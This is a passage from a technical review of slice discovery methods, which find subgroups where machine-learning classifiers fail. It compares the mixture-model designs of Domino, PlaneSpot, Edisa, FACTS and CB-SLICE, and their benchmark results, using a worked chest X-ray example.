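Judging by the standard errors reported for PlaneSpot on 50 set-ups, the uncertainty in each discovery rate here is probably 7 to 10 percentage points. The test therefore supports a gamma of 10 over 5, but can't show whether 10 is better than 15. It also didn't include the package's default of 1. PlaneSpot's discovery rate similarly rose from 57% with zero weight on confidence to 95% at the best weight, then fell to 87% at the highest.

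The effect of the embedding weight seems to depend on the dataset. On CoLA, the classifier misclassified 38% of the sentences that Edisa flagged at a weight of 0.01, 63% at 0.15 and 43% at 0.5. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, the share stayed between 54% and 63% for weights from 0.01 to 1. The peak on CoLA is probably less sharp than it looks, because it is based on only 38 flagged sentences and Hua and colleagues had tuned the method on other examples from CoLA.

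The best weights also depended on the purpose. To flag errors in unlabelled text, Hua and colleagues gave the classifier's confidence ten times the weight of the term that contains the true label. To explain known errors, they reversed the ratio. When they raised the label term's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 in the flagging task, the share of correct flags fell from 61% to 40% on CoLA and from 59% to 37% on QNLI. They attribute this to the fitted groups relying on labels that new examples don't have. Konforti and colleagues tuned a comparable weight for each classifier and arrived at 5 for one and 40 for another on the same collection of faces.

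There is less evidence about the number of components. Plumb and colleagues left Domino's number at its default. Konforti and colleagues varied the number in their own method on the digit pairs, and precision-at-10 levelled off between five and ten groups. That range does not carry over to Domino, because their method fits only the misclassified examples, while Domino also needs components for the correct ones. When they ran Domino for comparison, they chose its number of slices by the silhouette score, which gave 14, 5 and 6 for three classifiers trained on the same photographs of cats and dogs. The silhouette score does not measure whether the classifier fails on the clusters.

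Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to adjust gamma by inspection, lowering it when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not underperform on them. Underperformance is easy to measure, but users must judge coherence themselves, and real applications have no ground-truth slices to check that judgement against. A user who expects a problem with chest drains may keep adjusting gamma until a slice seems to show one. Eyuboglu and colleagues criticise manual inspection of errors as prone to confirmation bias, but adjusting gamma by inspection reintroduces some of that bias.

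Repeatedly adjusting the weights also raises the risk of picking a chance finding, because it produces more candidate slices to choose from. If each run returns five slices, trying five values of gamma gives 25 candidates, and trying five values for each of the two separate weights gives 125.

Yu and colleagues choose a slice by measurement rather than by the user's eye. They split the validation data in half, search one half at several coherence weights, and apply each result to the other half. They then keep the most compact slice whose accuracy on that second half is at least 15 percentage points below the overall accuracy. The same rule would work for gamma, since it needs only embeddings and errors. However, splitting the data leaves less for the search. A slice of 50 X-rays would have about 25 in each half, too few to estimate a component's 128 means and 128 variances with any precision.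 And because the second half is used to choose the slice, an unbiased estimate of the slice's error rate requires a third set of data.

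## What other mixture-model designs have been tried?

Researchers have built at least four other slice discovery methods on Gaussian mixtures. Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot for images, Hua and colleagues designed Edisa for text, and Konforti and colleagues designed CB-SLICE for classifiers that predict named concepts before they predict the class. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, train a second, deliberately biased classifier before they fit the mixture. The methods differ in four choices:

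| Method | Representation | Error signal | Examples clustered | Number of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP or similar embedding, 128 dimensions | True and predicted class | All together | 25, fixed in advance |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own last hidden layer, 2 dimensions | Confidence in the true class | One class at a time | Chosen by an information criterion |
| Edisa | Text embedding, 128 dimensions | Label minus predicted probabilities, and the probabilities themselves | All together | 128, fixed in advance |
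| FACTS | CLIP embedding | Raw outputs of the biased classifier | One class at a time | 36 per class, fixed in advance |
| CB-SLICE | Scores for named concepts | True and predicted concepts | Errors only | Chosen where the fit levels off |

### Confidence instead of labels

PlaneSpot handles each class separately. For the collapsed lungs in the invented test set, it would work as follows:

1. Take the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer for all 2,000 collapsed lungs.
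2. Compress them to two coordinates with scvis, and rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1.
3. Append the classifier's confidence that the lung is collapsed, multiplied by a weight *w*.
4. Fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to the three coordinates, and keep the number that the information criterion favours.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Biologists use scvis to sort cells into types. It trains a network to compress each input to two numbers, so that similar inputs stay close together and a second network can reconstruct the input from those numbers. Plumb and colleagues chose it because finding a rare cell type resembles finding a small slice. PlaneSpot found 85% of planted failures with scvis and 70% with principal component analysis.

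A confidence score is more detailed than a predicted label. A collapsed lung scored at 45% confidence and one scored at 1% are both false negatives, but the second is a much worse mistake. Working within one class also avoids the false confusion matrix that Domino's independence assumption can produce. The mixture is also small, with at most ten parameters per component in three dimensions, compared with 259 in Domino.

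With more than two classes, PlaneSpot has the same limits as searching for high loss within each class. Low confidence doesn't show which wrong class the classifier chose, and no slice can span several classes.

A Gaussian treats a mixed group differently from a categorical term as well. Suppose the classifier gives a confidence of about 90% to the 160 undrained lungs it gets right and about 10% to the 240 it misses, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each set. A single Gaussian has to stretch over both sets. Splitting it in two raises the log-likelihood by

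$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.156}{0.0025}-0.67\approx 1.39$$

nats per X-ray, even if the images themselves don't differ. The fraction compares the variance of the confidence before and after the split, and 0.67 is the cost of dividing the component's weight. In Domino, the same split gains nothing at gamma 1. PlaneSpot is therefore more likely to report the misses alone, with an error rate of 100%, than the undrained patients, with their true rate of 60%.

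The weight *w* is also less like gamma than it looks because, as with Domino's embeddings, rescaling a coordinate has no effect if each Gaussian has its own variance in it. Any *w* above zero then affects the result only through the starting clusters and the small constant that programs add to each variance. With scikit-learn's constant of 0.000001 and the *w* of 0.025 that Plumb and colleagues chose, no component can have a standard deviation in confidence below 4 percentage points.

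Edisa keeps more information about the error. It turns the true label into a vector *yᵢ* with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and subtracts the vector of predicted probabilities *qᵢ*. Hua and colleagues call the result the error-distance, *eᵢ* = *yᵢ* − *qᵢ*. Each component has a Gaussian for the embedding, one for the error-distance and one for the probabilities, with a separate exponent on each:

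$$f_{ij}=w_j\;\mathcal N(z_i)^{a}\;\mathcal N(e_i)^{b}\;\mathcal N(q_i)^{c}$$

EM fits the mixture, as in Domino. If the classifier gives a collapsed lung a 10% probability of being collapsed, the error-distance is (0.9, −0.9). If it gives a healthy lung a 90% probability of being collapsed, the error-distance is (−0.9, 0.9), so the signs distinguish missed collapses from false alarms. With many classes, the most negative coordinate identifies the wrong class to which the classifier gave the highest probability. Confident correct predictions have error-distances near zero whatever their class, and the mixture's term for the predicted probabilities separates them by class.

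According to Hua and colleagues, using only Gaussians makes Edisa easier to tune than Domino because more settings work well. But Edisa is still sensitive to some settings. On the CoLA grammar data, raising the embedding's exponent from 0.5 to 1 cut the number of flagged sentences from 28 to one. Removing the embedding lowered the share of flagged examples that were real errors from 63% to 47% on CoLA, but only from 60% to 58% on QNLI, where the classifier's probabilities and labels alone performed almost as well.

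### Learning from a more biased classifier

FACTS targets misleading correlations, such as the one between collapsed lungs and drains. A large network can memorise the training examples that break the correlation, which hides the network's reliance on it. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore train another classifier on the same data with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simple rules. In one test, an ordinary network's training accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher on examples that followed the correlation than on those that broke it. With strong weight decay, the gap was 23 points.

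They try penalties from 0.001 to 2 and stop each training run when training accuracy peaks. They then keep the network whose probabilities for the true label vary most within each class. High variance suggests that the network is confidently right about some members of a class and confidently wrong about others, as it would be if it relied only on the drain.

The next step is a mixture for each class, fitted by EM to the CLIP embeddings *zᵢ* and the biased network's raw outputs, or logits, *bᵢ*:

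$$\sum_i\log\sum_j w_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\mathcal N(b_i;\nu_j,\Lambda_j)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α plays the role of gamma. As in Domino, FACTS starts the fit from the confusion matrix and uses a diagonal covariance for the embedding, but it uses a full covariance for the logits. It then assigns each example to its most likely component and ranks the components by accuracy.

The biased network would probably miss nearly all 400 undrained lungs, including the 160 that the original classifier got right. Its logits would then be similar across the group, which would help keep the group in one slice, and a user could measure the original classifier's true error rate, 60%, on all 400. When gamma is high, Domino's use of predicted labels separates the lungs the classifier got right from those it missed.

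In a test with six classes of photographs, the logits mattered more than the embeddings. Precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most probable members that belong to the planted slice, was 0.58 with logits alone, 0.38 with embeddings alone and 0.62 with both. But the test favours logits because each background is paired with exactly one class, such as rocks with mammals and grass with birds. When the biased network misclassifies a bird as a mammal, the background is almost certainly rock. In a two-class problem, several causes could push the logits in the same direction, and FACTS would have to rely on the embeddings to separate them.

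FACTS also needs the training data and several extra training runs, so a hospital that bought a finished classifier couldn't use FACTS on it. Yenamandra and colleagues limit the method to correlations and leave mislabelled and ambiguous examples to later work. They also assume that each image has at most one misleading attribute.

### Clustering only the mistakes

CB-SLICE requires a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier in two parts. One part predicts named concepts, such as "blonde hair" or "heavy makeup", from the image, and the other predicts the class from the concepts alone. A user can overwrite a concept and see how the predicted class changes.

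The method first collects the misclassified validation examples and selects the concepts that matter most for them. Let *ĉᵢ* be the predicted probability of concept *i*, *ŷ* the predicted class distribution, and *ŷ*₍₀₎ and *ŷ*₍₁₎ the distributions after setting the concept to absent or present. The score is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{(0)}\Vert\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{(1)}\Vert\hat y)$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

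This score weights the two outcomes by the classifier's own probabilities, so it differs from the effect of correcting a concept. Suppose the classifier failed to recognise a concept in an image, and marking it as present would raise the probability of the correct class from 10% to 90%, a divergence of 1.76. Marking the concept as absent changes nothing, since Konforti and colleagues round concept predictions before passing them on. If the classifier gave the concept a probability of 40%, the score is 0.4 × 1.76 = 0.70, but if it gave 1%, the score is only 0.018. The filter can therefore miss a concept that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

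CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariances to the concepts' logits, *h* = ln(*ĉ*/(1 − *ĉ*)), for the errors only. Two linear classifiers try to predict each example's concepts from its responsibilities. One predicts the true concept values and the other the values that the model predicted. Their cross-entropy losses join the mixture's negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\log\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal N(h_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;+\;\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{\text{true}}+\mathcal L_{\text{pred}})$$

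With λ = 0 this is a plain Gaussian mixture. A larger λ favours components whose members share the same true and predicted concepts.

The extra losses closely resemble Domino's categorical terms. If every example belongs wholly to one component, a linear classifier can give only one probability per component for each concept, and the best value is the share of the component's members with that concept. Each example then adds −ln *pⱼ*(*c*) to the loss for each concept, as labels and predictions do in Domino, and λ plays the role of gamma. Unlike Domino, CB-SLICE computes responsibilities from the logits alone, so it can assign a new image without its true label.

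To rank the slices, CB-SLICE combines misprediction coherence, MC, with compactness, SC:

$$\text{score}_j=\left(1-e^{-N_j/\tau}\right)\cdot\tfrac12\left(\text{MC}_j+\frac{1+\text{SC}_j}{2}\right)$$

MC is 1 when all members have the same wrong prediction and 0 when their predictions spread evenly over the classes. SC is the average cosine similarity between the members' logits and the slice's centre. The factor in front penalises small slices, so a slice of size τ keeps 63% of its score. If 90% of a slice's misclassified members in a two-class problem are predicted to be the same class and SC is 0.8, then MC is 0.53 and the score before the size penalty is 0.72.

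CB-SLICE uses only incorrect predictions, so it doesn't need components to describe correct ones, and large groups of easy examples can't crowd out small slices. But this means every slice has an error rate of 100%, and the ranking doesn't show whether the classifier usually gets similar examples wrong. Errors scattered at random could still form compact groups. *VISLIX* provides one way to compare errors with similar correct predictions. It works on object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects, and first clusters the false positives and false negatives. It then adds each correct detection that is closer to a slice's nearest member than the members typically are to each other, and computes the slice's precision and recall.

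The other main limitation is that CB-SLICE needs named concepts. It can't cluster on drains, for example, if nobody has listed them as a concept. Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to label their cat and dog photographs with concepts automatically, but someone still has to supply the list, and the labels may be wrong.

A user with an ordinary classifier also has to train a bottleneck model, which may make different errors. On water birds photographed on land, an ordinary network was right 75% of the time, while two bottleneck models were right 48% and 64% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 44 such images, but slices found in one model still need to be checked in the other.

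### Setting the number of groups

PlaneSpot chooses the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which accepts a more complex mixture only if the log-likelihood rises by more than half the number of added parameters times ln *n*, where *n* is the number of images. With ten parameters per component and 2,000 images of collapsed lungs, a new component must add about 5 × 7.6 = 38 nats. In Domino, with 259 parameters per component and 10,000 X-rays, it would have to add about 1,190. A slice of 50 X-rays would then have to add 24 nats per image, so the criterion would usually reject it. Compressing to two dimensions makes the criterion much more practical.

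PlaneSpot still doesn't guarantee good groups. Plumb and colleagues examined ten set-ups in which it had mostly merged several planted failures into one cluster. In eight of them, a person could easily see the failures as separate groups in the two-dimensional map, so the clustering caused the error, not the compression. In maps of real photographs, they found known failures in small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

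Edisa and FACTS use a deliberately large fixed number of components, on the assumption that users will look only at the worst ones. In the photograph test, FACTS fits 36 components to each of six classes, or 216 in all. One version of the test has 1,979 validation images, so the average component has about nine images, which is very few for estimating a mean and variance in every direction of an embedding.

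For CB-SLICE, Konforti and colleagues chose the number of components and λ together, based on the accuracy of the two linear classifiers. The chosen number of components ranged from 7 to 16. This selection method needs no ground-truth slices, but it probably favours a large λ, because λ multiplies these classifiers' training losses.

### Outputs without fixed classes

A language model that answers questions in free text has no fixed set of classes, so Domino's label and prediction terms don't apply. If someone can grade the answers, a single variable can replace both terms. Let *aᵢ* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let *sⱼ* be component *j*'s probability of a correct answer. The objective becomes

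$$\sum_i\log\sum_j w_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\left[s_j^{\,a_i}(1-s_j)^{1-a_i}\right]^{\gamma}$$

In the M-step, gamma cancels as it does for Domino's class probabilities, and the solution is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i r_{ij}\,a_i$$

which is the accuracy on the component. The error rate 1 − *sⱼ* no longer depends on a false independence assumption, so a user can rank components by it directly. The fitting can start from two cells, correct and incorrect, instead of a full confusion matrix. This removes Domino's limit of five classes, so the same version would also work for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

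The drawback is that the mixture no longer separates types of error. In Domino, splitting the earlier component of 50 false positives and 50 false negatives with similar embeddings by error type gains 0.69 nats per example at gamma 1. In the new version, every *aᵢ* is 0 and *sⱼ* is 0 both before and after the split, so the gain is zero at any gamma. Splitting correct answers from incorrect ones gains (γ − 1)*H*, where *H* is the entropy of *aᵢ* in the component. A high gamma therefore groups errors together but doesn't sort them by type. If a language model fails on geography questions partly because it confuses places with the same name and partly because it uses outdated borders, the two problems stay together unless the questions have different embeddings.

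A grader could record the kind of mistake, such as a wrong fact, a wrong format or a refusal, and the mixture model could replace its correct-or-incorrect term with a categorical term for these kinds. This would restore the separation only for γ above 1, because the gain is again (γ − 1) times an entropy. For Domino, γ = 1 is enough because of its independence assumption.

For language models, *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead includes the type of error in the embedding. It has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, and embeds this description together with the question. It then clusters the failures with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves outliers unassigned. Wrong answers to similar questions can therefore fall into different clusters, though this depends on how well GPT-5.2 describes the mistakes. Like CB-SLICE, *ProbeLLM* clusters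 only failures, so the clusters don't show how often the tested model succeeds on similar questions.

*FailureScope* (2026) collects correct-or-incorrect grades from many language models, which provides more information than grades from one model. It clusters tasks using both their meaning and the record of which models passed them, so tasks that different models fail can end up in different clusters. With most of the weight on the pass records, it found 25 clusters, but their silhouette score was only 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, so they overlap a good deal. The clusters also describe failures that models share, which may not be the ones that matter most for a particular model.

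People can also provide information about error types. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments. An algorithm chooses errors that may belong to the same slice, and an annotator checks whether they share a pattern. On several slices, the best strategies reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice-membership labels.

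Some recent methods don't use clustering. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares clustering embeddings with prompting GPT-4o to describe what a set of wrong answers have in common. One version of the prompt also includes correct answers for contrast. For object detection, *GH-ESD* uses a language model to propose causes of failure, finds matching objects with vision-language models, and tests statistically whether errors are more common among those objects.

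Text continuations are hard to grade because many are acceptable. *BehaviorBox* therefore compares two language models by the probability each gives to the word that actually comes next. It appends the two probabilities to a 768-number embedding of the word in its context. They would otherwise have little influence beside the embedding, as happens when one appends the loss before clustering, so BehaviorBox scales them up so that they make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude.

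Instead of a mixture, BehaviorBox then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few of 3,000 learned features. A word can have several features, which suits overlapping slices better than a mixture does. BehaviorBox keeps a feature if the two models' probabilities differ enough on the words where the feature is strongest, for example by a median of more than 0.1. Such a feature marks text that one model predicts better than the other, though both may predict it well or both badly.

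## How often do these methods find errors known to be there?

Nobody has a complete list of what a real classifier gets wrong, so researchers test slice discovery methods on failures that they have planted themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their tests in five steps:

1. Take a dataset with detailed labels. Choose one label for the classifier to predict and another that defines the slice.
2. Alter the training data so that a classifier will probably fail on the slice.
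3. Train a classifier, and keep it only if its accuracy on the slice is more than 10 percentage points lower than on the rest of the data.
4. Run the slice discovery method on the validation data, without the slice labels.
5. Apply the found slices to the test data and compare them with the slice labels.

The researchers altered the data in three ways, one for each cause of failure they had identified. To create a rare slice, they cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. To create a correlation slice, they removed examples until the correlation between the target and another attribute was between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice consists of the examples that break the correlation, such as collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. To create a noisy-label slice, they mislabeled 1% to 30% of a subclass. The data were celebrity faces, ImageNet photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second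 recordings of brain activity (EEG) used to detect seizures.

A trained classifier makes scoring harder because it may also fail on groups that nobody planted. A method that reports one of those groups has found a real problem but gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers by drawing each predicted probability at random. A simulated classifier is right on 40% of the slice and on 75% or 80% of everything else. Its errors outside the slice are scattered at random, so the planted slice is probably the only coherent failure. Simulated classifiers are less realistic, however, because they are equally likely to miss any member of the slice with a given label, while a real network misses some kinds of image more than others.

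The main study had 1,235 settings with trained classifiers: 984 on photographs, 221 on chest X-rays and 30 on EEG. Another 1,603 settings used simulated classifiers.

### What precision-at-10 measures and misses

The score in these tests is precision-at-10, taken from the best found slice:

$$\text{precision-at-10}=\max_j\;\frac{|T_j\cap S|}{10}$$

Here *Tⱼ* is the set of the ten most probable members of found slice *j*, and *S* is the planted slice. If there are several planted slices, the score is the average of their maxima.

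Suppose the planted slice is the 400 undrained lungs of the invented test set, and a method returns five slices:

| Found slice | Members | Undrained lungs in the top ten | Undrained lungs among all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9 | 40 |
| 2 | 600 | 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 250 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The precision-at-10 is 0.9, but the first slice contains only 10% of the 400 undrained lungs, and a doctor would waste time reviewing the other four slices. A method that returned all 400 undrained lungs and nothing else would score only slightly higher, at 1.0.

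Low coverage can also mislead a user about the problem. Plumb and colleagues point to an example in the Domino paper where the planted slice was people with glasses, but the top images showed men with glasses. The score is high because every image belongs to the slice, yet a user might conclude that the classifier is biased against men.

A score of 0.5 is much more impressive on a small slice than on a large one, because a method can score higher by chance when the slice is large. Suppose half the images have the target label, half have the other attribute, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A quarter of the images then break the correlation, and five random groups would score 0.41 on average. For a slice that makes up 1% of the data, five random groups would score about 0.04.

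Plumb and colleagues replaced precision-at-10 with two measures that account for coverage and false findings. A found slice matches a planted slice if at least 80% of its members belong to that planted slice. A planted slice counts as discovered if its matches together contain at least 80% of it. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted slices discovered, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of found slices that match no planted slice. Combining matches makes sense because a user who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras.

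In the example above, the first slice found just qualifies as a match, but it covers too little, so the discovery rate is zero. The false discovery rate would be 80%, but Plumb and colleagues leave out any set-up in which a method discovers nothing, which makes methods that often fail completely look better than they are.

### Domino's results in 2022

With trained classifiers, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This share depends on the precision required to count a slice as found, and Eyuboglu and colleagues don't state the threshold they used.

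One experiment tested the mixture model separately from the embedding by running Domino's mixture and the earlier methods on the same cross-modal embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the mixture had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, and the next best method, GEORGE, scored about half that. Domino scored about 0.52 on these kinds of slice in two later studies of trained classifiers, so the 0.639 probably comes from simulated classifiers.

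The exception was correlation slices in photographs, where the confusion matrix did better. This matters because 706 of the 1,235 trained settings (57%) have correlation slices. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, and the mixture model's improvement over earlier methods was largest on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues then kept the mixture model fixed and changed the embedding. For simulated classifiers, embeddings trained with text did best on all three kinds of data:

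| Data | Embedding trained with text | Best embedding trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.57 (CLIP) | about 0.48 (BiT) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.77 (ConVIRT) | 0.70 (BiT) |
| EEG | 0.70 | 0.53 |

BiT is a large network trained on images alone. ConVIRT learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and Eyuboglu and colleagues trained it on the same X-ray collection as the test X-rays, but on different patients. ConVIRT's advantage may therefore come partly from training on similar X-rays, and not only from the text.

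For trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT. Both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own activations, which GEORGE and Spotlight normally use. A good general-purpose embedding helped in this case, whether or not it was trained with text. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature such as a drain has to represent it in its activations.

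### SpotCheck: tests where every failure is known

A classifier tested on photographs may always have failures that nobody planted. Plumb and colleagues avoided this in SpotCheck, the test with generated images of shapes that they also used to tune gamma. A planted slice might be images with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. Every training image in a planted slice had the wrong label, so the classifier was right on almost none of the images inside these slices and about 99% of those outside.

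They generated 100 set-ups, each with six to eight varying features and one to three planted slices. Five to seven features defined each slice. Each method could return up to ten slices. They compared Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, their own mixture-model method, with Barlow, which divides the features of a separate network with a decision tree. They then repeated the comparison on two collections of photographs, COCO and OpenImages:

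| Method | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 61% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | 39% |

The standard errors of the discovery rates are 3 to 5 percentage points, so the order of the top three on OpenImages is uncertain.

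All four methods did worse when a classifier had more planted slices. All except Spotlight also did worse when more features defined a slice. Each extra feature roughly halves the number of matching images, so these slices are smaller as well as more specific. Every method had trouble finding slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from outside networks, were more sensitive to the kind of feature than PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own activations.

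Plumb and colleagues also checked where the images from undiscovered slices ended up. For Domino, 38% of these images were in found slices that were pure enough to count as matches, but the matches covered too little of the planted slice. Under precision-at-10, these cases could have counted as successes. Another 36% were in found slices that merged several planted ones, and 24% were in found slices with too many unrelated images.

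On COCO, the classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. In 25 of the 90 set-ups, mislabelling the training images failed to teach the network all the intended errors, so Plumb and colleagues dropped these set-ups. They also lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. Even with this easier standard, PlaneSpot discovered only about half of the planted slices. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate false discovery rates, because a found slice that matches nothing planted might be a real failure of the classifier.

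The COCO results confirmed that several planted slices are harder to find than one, and that specific slices are harder to find than broad ones. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the classifier had a single planted slice defined by one kind of object, but PlaneSpot did better when there were two or three such slices.

### Grouping errors by their cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, define coherence differently. For them, a slice is coherent if the classifier gets its members wrong for the same reason. Their method, InfEmbed, looks for the reason in the training data. It estimates the influence of a training example *z′* on a test example *z*, which is how much the loss on *z* would change if one removed *z′* and retrained the network:

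$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the same training examples influence two test examples in the same way, InfEmbed treats their predictions as having the same cause. A full list of influences has one number for every training example, so the method compresses the information into an embedding of 100 numbers per test example, then clusters the embeddings with k-means.

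Wang and colleagues show what makes two examples similar when only the network's last layer counts. Ignoring *H*, the similarity is

$$(y-q)^{\top}(y'-q')\;\times\;x^{\top}x'$$

where *y* is the true label written as a vector, *q* is the vector of predicted probabilities and *x* is the input to the last layer. If the classifier gives two collapsed lungs a 10% probability of being collapsed, the first factor is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. For one such lung and a healthy lung with a 90% probability of being collapsed, it is −1.62. For one such lung and a collapsed lung that the classifier recognises with 99% confidence, it is only 0.018. The method therefore tends to separate false negatives from false positives and errors from confident correct predictions, without a weight like gamma that the user has to tune.

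Errors in a slice can share a cause that a user would be unlikely to guess from the misclassified images alone. On ImageNet, InfEmbed put misclassified vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same slice. The training images that most increased the loss on this slice all contained clock hands, which look somewhat like thin snakes.

In another test, Wang and colleagues planted a misleading signal in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one age group and left the test images unchanged. For all three signals, the worst slice that InfEmbed returned consisted of test images from that age group. About 80% of the most harmful training images contained the planted signal, so the method also pointed to the source of the errors. But InfEmbed needs the training data and the network's gradients, while Domino needs only the network's predictions.

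Wang and colleagues used trained classifiers to compare InfEmbed with Domino on dcbench, the benchmark built from the Domino settings. InfEmbed had the higher precision-at-10 in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. The exception was noisy-label slices in EEG, where Domino scored 0.90 against 0.81, but only ten settings were of this type. On chest X-rays, InfEmbed's lead was large for rare slices (0.57 against 0.39) and negligible for correlation slices (0.62 against 0.60).

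They also repeated SpotCheck with fewer image features. InfEmbed discovered 91% of the planted slices, with an uncertainty of 9 percentage points, and PlaneSpot discovered 85%. InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, at 15% compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. This is weak evidence that InfEmbed is better than PlaneSpot.

### Searching for groups of near neighbours

MCSD, a method by Yu and colleagues, searches for high-loss images with many near-neighbour links to each other. It links each image to its ten nearest neighbours, and the slice usually holds 1% or 5% of the data. With a coherence weight of 1, an image with a loss of 0.5 and four links to the slice adds 4.5 to the total that MCSD maximises, while an isolated image with a loss of 4 adds 4.

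MCSD returns one slice at a time, so a user who wants more has to remove the first slice and run MCSD again. It is also slower than Domino. On 16,811 images, MCSD took 171 seconds and Domino took 26.

Yu and colleagues tested it on the 886 publicly available dcbench settings, all of which use photographs and trained classifiers. They noticed that in many settings the classifier did better on some of the "failing" slices than on the data as a whole, so they scored only the slice with the lowest accuracy in each setting. If the 2022 study included these slices, some of Domino's misses were groups that no method should have reported.

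MCSD had the highest precision-at-10 on all three slice types, and Domino came second. The results for photographs can be set beside those of Wang and colleagues:

| Slice type | Domino (Wang and colleagues) | InfEmbed | Domino (Yu and colleagues) | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Noisy label | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

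The table doesn't show that InfEmbed is a better method than MCSD, even though its scores are higher, because Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 percentage points between the two studies. That difference is as large as most of the improvements over Domino. In both studies, though, the newer method scores higher than Domino on photographs.

MCSD also had the highest compactness, or links per image, but compactness is part of what it maximises, so this is little evidence that people would find its slices easier to understand. Precision-at-10 is the fairer test because it uses labels that MCSD had no access to.

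### CB-SLICE and the value of concept labels

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and others on four datasets, each with two planted or known slices. Because CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model, they tested the other methods on two such models and on a standard network as well. The precision-at-10 scores were:

| Dataset | Domino, standard network | Domino, two bottleneck models | CB-SLICE, two bottleneck models |
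|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.72 and 0.62 | 0.78 and 0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.61 | 0.63 and 0.64 | 0.92 and 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.75 | 0.70 and 0.86 | 0.82 and 0.91 |
| Digit pairs | 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.41 | 0.95 and 1.00 |

In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, and the two known slices are the water birds against land and the land birds against water. Domino's score of 0.53, the highest of any method on the standard network, means that ten or eleven of 20 images belonged to the right slice. Konforti and colleagues also measured how much of the entire best-matching slice belonged to the known slice. For Domino on the standard network, this was only 5%, so a user who looked past the top ten would have seen mostly unrelated birds.

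On the bottleneck models, the same share was 17% and 24% for Domino and 70% and 76% for CB-SLICE. Part of that difference arises because CB-SLICE clusters only errors. Undrained lungs make up 48% of the errors in the invented test set, so ten errors drawn at random would score about 0.48.

CB-SLICE also had labels for the attributes that define the slices, whereas Domino had to recover those attributes from embeddings. CB-SLICE's concepts for Waterbirds included the background, and those for the celebrity faces included blonde hair and heavy makeup. For the digit pairs, Konforti and colleagues coloured most of the (1, 1) pairs red to create a misleading correlation, then added "red" to the list of concepts. The comparison is fair for a user who has such labels, but that user could also calculate the accuracy for each combination of attributes directly, as Slice Finder does for tables. The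 scores don't measure how well CB-SLICE would find a failure that depends on an attribute missing from the list.

### Why the rankings change

In all five studies, the researchers' own method came first overall. PlaneSpot ranked first in SpotCheck but last in the study by Yu and colleagues, where its precision-at-10 was between 0.18 and 0.29. Some such reversals have identifiable causes.

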